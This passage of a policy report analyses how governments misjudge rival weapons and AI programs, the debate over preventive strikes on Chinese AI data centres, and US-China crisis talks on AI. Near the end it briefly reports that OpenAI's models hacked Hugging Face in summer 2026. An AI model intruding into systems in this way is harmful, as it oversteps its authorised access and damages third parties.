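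He went further at an online event in early September. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. He discussed measures ranging from diplomacy and cyber operations to physical attacks on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. He acknowledged that such attacks could lead to full-scale war between the two countries.

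Some headlines misreported this as a plan of attack. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes this mistake in both its title and its AI-generated summary. Wilkins's "time to consider" was closer to Stokes's proposal. Stokes had asked the government to study strikes as one option, which is a serious step but well short of recommending one.

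Stokes's question about intelligence amounts to asking what evidence could push the probability of danger above the strike threshold. It is a good question because officials who answered it before a crisis would find it harder to lower their standard during one. President Bush had a standard of this kind for Syria's reactor in 2007, but his agencies had photographs of its interior. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case an honest agency might have to say that it could never collect enough evidence. A list of required evidence can also distort the search for it, as the KGB's list of indicators did in London.

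### Hartung and Hu Xijin

蕃新聞 reports that William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called the idea extremely reckless. He objected that the United States would risk war between two nuclear powers only because a data centre might be used for AGI.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, wrote on 5 September that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. He proposed retaliating against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. Hu said he did not want a war, and that only the prospect of terrible consequences would deter an attack.

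Hu was trying to raise C in the formula for the strike threshold. With the earlier figures of q = 0.5 and L = 100, raising C from 20 to 60 lifts the threshold from 40% to 120%, so if an American president believed the threat of retaliation, they would not attack even if they were certain of the danger. Hu's idea of hitting data centres in return has a precedent. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history.

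Hu argued that Stokes's government experience and present job meant nobody should dismiss his ideas as one man's fantasy. That is fair, since think tanks like CNAS do influence officials, but Stokes does not decide American policy, and his ideas are weak evidence of what the American government intends. An American analyst would have no better grounds for treating Hu's article as a guide to Chinese war plans, since Hu no longer edits the newspaper and does not decide Chinese policy.

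Other Chinese commentators read the episode differently. The news site Guancha (2026) reported in its headline that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. It acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but said that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, told Kankan News (2026) that the talk of attack showed American anxiety. That interpretation would give China a reason to carry on as before, whereas Hu saw a threat that China should arm against.

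### Does Beijing fear American AI?

Many participants in the American debate assume that China fears American superintelligence, or soon will. Delaney's forecast of Chinese sabotage rests on that assumption. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are "just as alert to the strategic importance of AI" as their American counterparts.

According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese perceptions agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and they think open models can win China influence abroad even if those models are less powerful. Stokes, writing for CNAS, similarly finds that AGI is not "the North Star" for Chinese developers as it is in Silicon Valley, at least for now, though it is moving up Beijing's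 list of priorities.

If this is right, Americans who expect China to sabotage their AI may be attributing their own beliefs to Chinese leaders. Americans could make the same error about Chinese projects. An analyst who assumes that every big data centre is part of a race to AGI will conclude that the one at Horinger is too, although Huawei may have built it largely to serve customers.

The Chinese experts may be making the opposite mistake. American AI companies openly plan for AI that does its own research. If that produces a jump in capability, the experts' belief in gradual competition will have been a false negative, and their calm could disappear quickly. Mazarr accepts that perceptions would change if either side faced a single threshold that threatened it with strategic defeat. What Chinese intelligence tells Xi Jinping is also not public, and it may be more alarming than what experts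 tell foreigners.

### Would a state attack on uncertain evidence?

Burdette and Demelash set out four considerations that make a preventive attack over AGI more or less likely. Import AI, Clark's newsletter, quotes the list, and each item has a counterpart in the formula for the strike threshold:

| What leaders consider | What makes an attack more likely |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | A large and lasting loss (higher L) |
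| Whether an attack would work | A good chance of stopping the rival (higher q) |
| What an attack would cost | Little retaliation or other damage (lower C) |
| Whether conflict with the rival is inevitable | A belief that war is coming anyway |

The last item does not appear separately in the formula, but it is easy to add. If leaders think there is a probability w that they will have to fight the same war later even if they hold back now, attacking costs them only an extra C(1 − w), and the threshold becomes

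C(1 − w)/(qL).

If C is 20, q is 0.5 and L is 100, the threshold for attacking is 40% for a government that sees no risk of a later war and 20% for one that puts that risk at 50%. The second government would attack on much weaker evidence, even though it considers the rival's AI no more dangerous than the first does.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. One reason to agree is that an attack needs several of these conditions at once. If each of the four had a 30% chance of holding and they were independent, all four would hold less than 1% of the time. But they are probably not independent. A leader who thinks AGI will bring decisive power may also think the rival will inevitably use it. In Two Moonshots, a single belief about first-mover advantage went along with preferences for aggressive options and for hurrying.

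*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This makes sense if the first state to build AGI can see what the technology does and has gained new weapons from it, because it would then be surer of the danger and less afraid of retaliation. By this reasoning, an American attack would be less likely if China were ahead, the situation Stokes discusses, than if the United States had already built AGI and China were catching up.

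Clark concludes from the paper that experts who convince leaders of AGI's power may raise the risk of war, because attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Keeping leaders ignorant wouldn't solve the problem, though, since they might then learn of the danger in the middle of a crisis.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller are more worried, because they consider what would happen if states adopted MAIM as a doctrine. In Mazarr's summary, they doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also expect the threat of attack to encourage states to rush, since a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block any later attack. They expect each side to study the other's AI "with an intensity verging on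 paranoia".

The first of these objections is hard to reconcile with the last, because if neither country could carry out the attack, neither would have much to fear from it. But an attack could cause a crisis without destroying a whole industry. China has only a handful of sites as large as Horinger, and a cyberattack on one important training run might be enough to bring retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Rehman and colleagues mistake self-defence for aggression, because a bid for superintelligent dominance can be considered an act of war. This argument holds only if the attacker has judged the project correctly. A country whose commercial data centre had been destroyed would not see the strike as self-defence, and the attacker might be unable to prove what the data centre had been for.

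The two assessments can be reconciled, because Burdette and Demelash judge how likely an attack is, while Rehman and colleagues warn about a policy that would make one more likely. If states prepared to sabotage each other, their attacks would be more likely to work and each would have more reason to expect conflict, both of which would lower the threshold for attacking. Mazarr does not think either country is behaving this way so far.

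RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. Uncertainty strengthened George W. Bush's case for war with Iraq but discouraged him from attacking Syria. Iraq had looked easy to defeat and China does not, so doubt would probably restrain an American president from bombing Chinese data centres. It might do less to prevent covert sabotage, because the president could hope that China would never find out who was responsible.

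## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the main cases in which governments or outside observers misjudged a rival's weapons, plans or AI. The times run from the first mistaken judgment until most officials or experts accepted the correction.

| Case | Direction of the error | Main cause | What exposed it | Time to correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | False positive | Guessing progress from Germany's science and industry | Captured papers | About 5 years | Helped to start the Manhattan Project |
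| First Soviet bomb, 1949 | False negative | Wrong figure for uranium | Radioactive dust | About 3 years | A shock that hastened rearmament |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | False positive | Counting what factories could build | Satellite photographs | 4 years | A larger arms build-up |
| False missile warnings, 1979–95 | False positive | Faulty equipment and a lost message | Other sensors and officers' judgment | Minutes | Brief alerts |
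| KGB search for a first strike, 1981–91 | False positive | Officers reporting what Moscow wanted | No attack came | About 10 years | Perhaps a higher risk of war in 1983 |
| Iraq before 1991 | False negative | Iraqi concealment | Inspectors and defectors | About a year | Fear of missing the next programme |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | False positive | Taking past deception as proof of present weapons | A search after the invasion | About 2 years | A war |
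| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Underestimate, then overestimate | Ignoring published research, then misreading a cost figure | The model's release, then tests | 8 months | A stock-market crash |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | False positive | A chatbot's mistake | A closer look at the report | Not public | A cancelled boarding |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | False positive in some headlines | Taking users' preferences for overall ability | Government tests | A week | None known |
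| OpenAI's pretraining, 2026 | False negative among outsiders | Secret figures | OpenAI published them | 9 months | None known |

The table omits Syria's reactor because American agencies seem to have judged it correctly, and Iran because nobody has settled what its leaders intended. People corrected mistakes quickly when they could check evidence that the original mistake had not affected, such as a second set of sensors, and slowly when that evidence was inside the rival's territory. The table cannot show how often estimates go wrong, because inquiries and historians study failures far more than routine successes.

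### Old beliefs and new evidence

Robert Jervis, who later studied the Iraq failure for the CIA, described the psychology of such errors in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that decision-makers fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. For example, two analysts might put the chance of a secret weapons programme at 60% and 40%, then read ten reports that are equally likely whether or not the programme exists. The reports should not change either estimate. But if each analyst treats every report as 1.3 times likelier under the theory they already favour, they become nearly certain of opposite conclusions, with estimates of 95% and 5%.

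Jervis did not consider it simply irrational to interpret new clues to fit existing beliefs. A single clue rarely means anything without some prior theory, and scientists also keep a good theory when one result contradicts it. The danger is that analysts count each reinterpreted clue as fresh support for the theory.

Analysts can interpret the same policy document differently. In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, takes the plan as confirmation that Party leaders now treat AGI as a goal. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Johnson relies on the plan's passages about AI agents and large scientific models, which a government would want whether it was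 pursuing AGI or only a more productive economy.

Analysts also tend to assume that a rival thinks as they do, an error they call mirror-imaging. In September 1962 American agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba because the risk seemed too great. A U-2 photographed the missiles less than a month later. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later maintained that it was Khrushchev who had miscalculated. That was a reasonable defense, but analysts have to allow for a rival's mistakes.

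Mirror-imaging a rival's AI program can cause errors in both directions. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, leading American companies mostly expect to reach AGI through AI that writes code and improves itself. Many prominent Chinese scientists think that human-level intelligence also needs a body, or at least experience of the physical world. An American who hears a Chinese official mention AGI may imagine a project much like OpenAI's, or may conclude from hearing nothing about self-improvement that nobody in China is working on it.

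That second conclusion would be wrong. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Five months earlier, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai had reported that its system found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement". Qian does not think they were hiding anything, because automating software work is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* similarly reports that a Wuhan trial of AI that learns from its surroundings had drawn no attention outside China.

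Jervis also found that people see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. They know about the quarrels and accidents within their own government, but see only what the rival government ends up doing. Johnson may be making this mistake about China. He connects competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, a Shanghai research programme and a Politburo meeting into one "state-directed project". Qian describes a looser system, in which scientists at state-backed laboratories interpret official plans creatively to justify research they already wanted to do. If she is right, a local AGI programme may reflect scientists' efforts to win grants more than Xi Jinping's wishes. Jervis's finding does not refute Johnson, however, because some governments do plan centrally, and China's does so more than most.

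### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examined why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack of December 1941 even though it had been reading Japan's diplomatic codes. She argued that the true signals arrived among a mass of irrelevant or misleading ones, which she called noise. In September, for example, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of the harbour. Tokyo wanted reports on ships in other ports too, so the request did not stand out, and its significance became obvious only after the attack.

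Anyone watching Chinese AI faces a lot of noise. Between April and August 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba each announced a major model and Z.ai announced two, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Most came with comparisons to the best American models. Vocabulary adds to the noise, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". A search of official documents will therefore find ordinary industrial policy along with plans for human-level machines, and collecting more documents does not help an analyst who cannot tell the two apart.

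### Who gains from the estimate

Organisations can make these errors worse. The Air Force, whose budget depended on the Soviet threat, gave the highest missile forecasts, and KGB officers in London kept their doubts to themselves. Rendall and colleagues compare AI companies' lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information who stood to gain from aggressive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

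Some of the people urging America to beat China in AI have had a financial interest in the race. Transformer reports that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked American intelligence officials in 2017 for billions of dollars in public money. He said OpenAI needed it to keep up with an "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way in China. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who soon afterwards co-wrote the MAIM proposal, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 urging a trillion-dollar effort to beat China, then founded a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

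Technical knowledge of AI does not make people experts on China. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes many conversations in which brilliant people in the industry said they were not China experts, then justified America's AI strategy with claims about what China would do.

A company can also gain by claiming a lead if it says the lead is in danger. On 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot released K3, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months. He said it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not trained on American models' answers. Anthropic was urging tighter export controls at the time (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

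A claim can be true even if the person making it has an interest in it. CAISI had put V4 about eight months behind, within Chhabra's range. His estimate of what the lead could have been is much harder to check, because nobody can retrain the Chinese models with the disputed data left out. Companies' interests also differ. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and calls the export controls "misguided". An official who hears from both Nvidia and Anthropic is somewhat protected from being misled by either, as Eisenhower was when the armed services disagreed, but both companies want Washington to believe that the competition with China matters a great deal.

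The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for policy groups that Transformer says helped shape the Biden administration's fear of Chinese AGI. In China, the minister of state security warned in September 2026 that hostile forces could use AI against the country, and named Claude and GPT as tools that make hacking easier. The warning is reasonable, but a security ministry tends to gain from such fears.

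Officials can cite the same rival as evidence for whatever they have already decided. After R1 came out in January, David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's AI rules. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's tests of DeepSeek as proof that American AI dominates. The testers may have done careful work, but someone who read only the announcements would have learned little about DeepSeek.

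Public information doesn't show whether anyone suppresses dissent inside the agencies that assess Chinese AI, but people who express doubt in public debate do face criticism. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

### Is some failure unavoidable?

Organisations that have made one error often swing to its opposite, as the American agencies did over Iraq between 1990 and 2002. The political scientist Richard Betts explained why reform tends to have this effect in his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*. The evidence before a surprise is usually ambiguous, and correcting one kind of mistake encourages another. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and after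 enough false alarms people ignore its warnings.

The warning system in this report's first example caught 80% of dangerous projects and raised an alarm for 10% of harmless ones. If the evidence from the two kinds of project follows two overlapping bell curves, catching 95% of the dangerous projects would mean raising an alarm for about 32% of the harmless ones. If 5% of all projects were dangerous, the chance that an alarm was correct would fall from 30% to 14%. An agency that had just missed a real weapon might well make this change, which would make a mistaken attack more likely.

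The reply to Betts is that agencies can also get better evidence, which moves the curves for dangerous and harmless projects further apart. If the gap grew by about 40%, analysts could catch 95% of dangerous projects while raising an alarm for only 9% of harmless ones, so they would miss fewer threats and raise fewer false alarms than before. Corona's photographs of Soviet missile launch sites were better evidence of this kind, and they let analysts reject the high forecasts without simply becoming more complacent. Betts accepted that modest improvement was possible. His argument rules out a system that never fails, and it is a good reason to distrust a reform that only makes analysts more or less alarmed.

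### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, disputes that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) takes the same position.

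Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and public services, rather than AGI. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, on average about nine times as much per company per year. Transformer adds that Beijing has not tried to pool the country's computing power in one programme, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that an AGI race has begun, although they accept that some people believe it has.

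The spending gap is weaker evidence than it looks because American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. A country that wanted AGI badly but could not get the hardware would also spend less and emphasize efficiency. Chan himself attributes China's approach partly to these limits. He also describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China self-sufficient in chips. Self-sufficiency would help China's factories but also remove the main obstacle to a race.

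Johnson thinks China is pursuing both AGI and widespread use of AI because each supports the other. The city of Beijing backed an institute for AGI in 2020 and adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" in 2023. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Johnson also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. After K3 and GLM-5.2 came out, The Wire China published an argument that people had been wrong to infer from Beijing's interest in practical uses that China was not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world).

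Qian takes a position between the two camps, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a call to "explore pathways" to AGI and lists this separately from general-purpose models, so the ambiguity of the Chinese term no longer explains the reference to AGI. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

The language has since changed further. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. Z.ai now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

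Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state now officially encourages the search for it. But there is no evidence that Beijing puts AGI ahead of its other aims, as a government in a race would. Much of what Johnson describes could therefore be true without contradicting Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose claim is about superintelligence and lasting dominance. This should reassure Americans about China's present intentions more than about its capabilities, since a company that automates its research to save money could still make a dangerous advance.

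The belief in a race could also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join a race if this belief becomes widespread. The American AI plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### Where AI differs from the older cases

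Governments built the bombs and missiles of the Cold War, but private companies build most frontier AI. Analysts of Iran could ask whether Khamenei had ordered a weapon, but a Chinese or American company can automate its research without an order from any head of state, so the absence of a government decision is much less reassuring. Attackers may also mistake a commercial plan for a national one. A government that wants to understand the technology has to ask companies that sell it, whereas some of Eisenhower's missile experts answered to him.

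Chinese developers publish a great deal, which gives outsiders an advantage that no analyst of Soviet missiles had, but it would be risky to rely on this continuing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, an American analyst might reason the same way, but DeepSeek could just have decided to charge for its models and keep its methods from competitors.

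AI also changes faster than governments usually write estimates. ABC News reports that K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index soon after its release in July, and ninth by mid-September. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX had released better models. An estimate of K3's rank that was correct in July would have been wrong by mid-September. The Soviet Union, by contrast, took years to replace its first ICBM.

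There is also no agreed unit for counting AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win. Chips can be counted, but the same chips can produce very different models. Estimates of how many months one country lags behind another depend on which tests are used. The lack of a unit also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. The Air Force forecast 200 Soviet launchers for a date when there were four, and eventually had to concede. If a government bombed a data centre because it believed a rival was six months from AGI, no count could prove it wrong, because experts cannot agree on what AGI is.

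## Checks on the analysis and on the decision to strike

After the Iraq intelligence failure, American reformers tried mainly to change how analysts work. Better analysis would also help with AI, but a careful estimate can still be wrong. Leaders therefore also need checks on the decision to strike and ways to learn more from the rival.

### Likelihood and confidence

In 2004 Congress ordered common standards for intelligence analysis, and in 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts have to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and explain any change from earlier judgments. The 2002 estimate on Iraq did little of this.

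A 2015 revision of the directive assigned percentage ranges to seven expressions of probability. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 80%. The agencies had needed such a scale since at least 1951, when they warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent later found that colleagues who had agreed on those words took them to mean anything from 20% to 80%. But the ranges are still too wide for some decisions. "Unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, so a leader told that a danger was "unlikely" would not know whether it was above or below a strike threshold of 40%.

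The directive also forbids analysts to combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, because readers confuse the two. A leader needs to know both. For example, two estimates might each put the danger at 30%, one based on years of good access to the rival and the other on the word of a single informant. Another month of work would barely change the first estimate but could move the second to 5% or 80%, so waiting is much more useful in the second case. Bush had both kinds of information about Syria's reactor, which his analysts believed was for weapons, though with low confidence.

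### Three explanations for a chip purchase

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible story. Analysts using it list all the reasonable explanations and judge how well each piece of evidence fits each one. They then favor the explanation with the least evidence against it, and check whether that result depends on one or two items that may be wrong or faked.

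Suppose a Chinese company buys a huge number of AI chips. It may be racing to AGI, building a commercial cloud service, or stockpiling chips in case of new sanctions.

| Evidence | Race to AGI | Commercial cloud | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is very large | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The company buys through front companies | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It installs the chips within weeks | Fits | Fits | Fits badly |
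| It advertises computing power for rent | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits badly |

The front companies look suspicious, but any Chinese buyer of restricted chips would need them, so they do not help to choose between the explanations. The cloud service is the strongest explanation because no evidence counts against it.

A leader cannot tell from this ranking how likely a race is. Suppose the analyst began with a 20% chance of a race, 50% of a cloud service and 30% of a stockpile. The analyst thinks quick installation is 90% likely in the first two cases and 10% likely in the third, and that an advertisement is 30%, 90% and 10% likely, respectively. Given both pieces of evidence, the chance of a cloud service is 88% and the chance of a race is 12%, which is still above the 10% threshold for the cyberattack described earlier. Without the advertisement, the chance of a race would be 27%. A racing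 company could easily fake an advertisement, so the analyst should find out whether real customers are renting the chips. The company might also be doing two of these things at once, which the usual form of the method does not allow for.

Experiments have given Heuer's method little support. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it made people less inclined to favour their first theory, but only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), David Mandel and two colleagues gave 50 analysts an invented problem with a known answer. Those who had just learned the method were better at recognising useful information but slightly less accurate in their conclusions. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the typical error by 61%. The method may still be worth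 using to show a reviewer why an analyst rejected an explanation.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Routine intelligence forecasts are more accurate than the famous failures suggest. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Alan Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. Their main fault was too much caution, since events they called probable happened more often than they had estimated.

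These results may not apply to a secret AI project. Mandel and Barnes could score only forecasts whose outcomes became known, and analysts who find out how their forecasts turned out can learn from them. An analyst who judges that a rival is close to AGI may never find out whether that judgment was correct.

Outside reviewers sometimes catch what intelligence agencies miss, but they can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 critics who thought the CIA too relaxed about Soviet forces persuaded its director, George H. W. Bush, to let outsiders, known as Team B, reassess the same evidence. Their most influential panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a gloomier view than the agencies'. It forecast that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about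 twice as many as they actually had by then. It found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound, but still suggested that they might have deployed such a system.

The official estimate that year was also unusually grim, although officials disputed how much Team B had influenced it. Team B had some reason to complain, since the agencies had forecast too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s, but nobody appointed a panel of optimists to balance it. The missile experts who reviewed the evidence in 1959 had been more useful because they knew how many tests to expect from a crash programme.

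A good reviewer of an AI estimate would need to know how developers train models. Pruet and colleagues write that security officials need better information from AI laboratories, just as Cold War strategists needed it from nuclear scientists. Most people with that knowledge work for AI companies, so a review panel should include people from companies with opposing interests.

### Before an attack

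A leader could require at least two independent kinds of evidence before attacking, such as satellite pictures and a source inside the company. In the report's first example, the probability of danger was 30% after one alarm and 77% after a second, independent one. If there is a 50% chance that the second source is just repeating the first, the second alarm raises the probability only to 41%. Requiring two alarms also means missing more real dangers. At that example's error rates, two independent sources would both raise a false alarm for only 1% of harmless projects, but would both detect only 64% of dangerous ones. The second source may also be too slow, as radar was for Petrov. Government tests of the model would be better evidence than either source, but governments usually can't run them until the model is released.

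Analysts can also write down in advance what evidence would show that the alarm was false. In the chip example, they might agree to withdraw the alarm if most of the chips turned out to be serving paying customers. A rule like this would have made it harder to explain away what inspectors found in Iraq. But searching for such evidence takes time, and a rival that learned what the analysts were looking for could fake it.

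Leaders can take reversible steps first, such as restricting chip sales or demanding an explanation in public. These leave room to correct a mistake, but they also warn the rival, which may hide its project or hurry. The diplomacy that Bush preferred in 2007 could have given Syria time to start its reactor. Some precautions also frighten the other side. American bomber crews might have done this when they started their engines in 1980. Covert sabotage is only partly reversible if the rival discovers it, because engineers can restart a training run but the attacker cannot undo the discovery.

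The quickest check is to ask the rival. A simple denial is weak evidence, because guilty states deny such things too. A request for access is more informative. Suppose an innocent state has a 40% chance of letting inspectors in, since it has commercial secrets to protect, and a guilty one has a 5% chance. If the suspicion starts at 30%, agreement would lower it to 5%, while refusal would raise it only to 40%. But asking shows the rival what the state suspects and perhaps how it knows, and a guilty rival could agree to talk just to gain time.

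### Crisis lines and the talks of 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects. Communication lines between the United States and China have been less reliable. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

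The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

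Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. On the day China confirmed the session, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is".

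Two days later, after Xi's state visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the US had agreed on a continuing dialogue, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

What followed is less clear. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

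After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. In the remarks published in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not say whether officials had held the planned second round or whether the alert channel was working.

A working channel could keep a state from mistaking a hack by another country's AI models for an attack by that country's government. In summer 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If they had hacked a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a prompt warning could have corrected that. But Bessent has described the channel as a way for each side to report serious incidents involving its own models, so it would expose a secret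 project only if the state running the project reported it. The Shenzhen agreement would not have helped with the Chinese ship wrongly suspected of carrying nuclear components either, because people ordered that boarding after a chatbot had misled them.

### Promises of restraint

The United States could also try to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a strategy that Patell and Guest call restraint. The adversary in the first example saw a 5% danger, partly because it put the chance of hostile use at 20%. Persuading it that the chance was 10% would halve the danger it saw, without slowing American AI.

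Such promises are hard to believe. A government with overwhelming power would have little to fear from breaking its word, and its leaders or their aims might have changed by the time it had that power. Backing the promise with a sacrifice does not solve this problem, because an aggressive government would willingly make the same sacrifice. It has even more to gain than a peaceful government from avoiding a preventive attack, since it also hopes to dominate afterwards.

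Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. If domination were worth 200 to an aggressive government, spending 50 beforehand would not change what it wanted to do later, but the threat of losing a deposit of 250 would. The difficulty is finding a holder whom the dominant state could not overpower.

They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave. A rival would then have to verify that the known models complied and that there were no secret ones. Ruling out secret models is especially hard and might require tracking computing power across the United States. Government promises also might not cover everything a rival feared. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension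 of American state power.

Ordinary diplomacy is less credible by comparison, as they acknowledge, because a state can easily give assurances it doesn't mean. But Washington could at least use regular meetings to find out whether a rival believed US assurances or was considering an attack.

### Resilience

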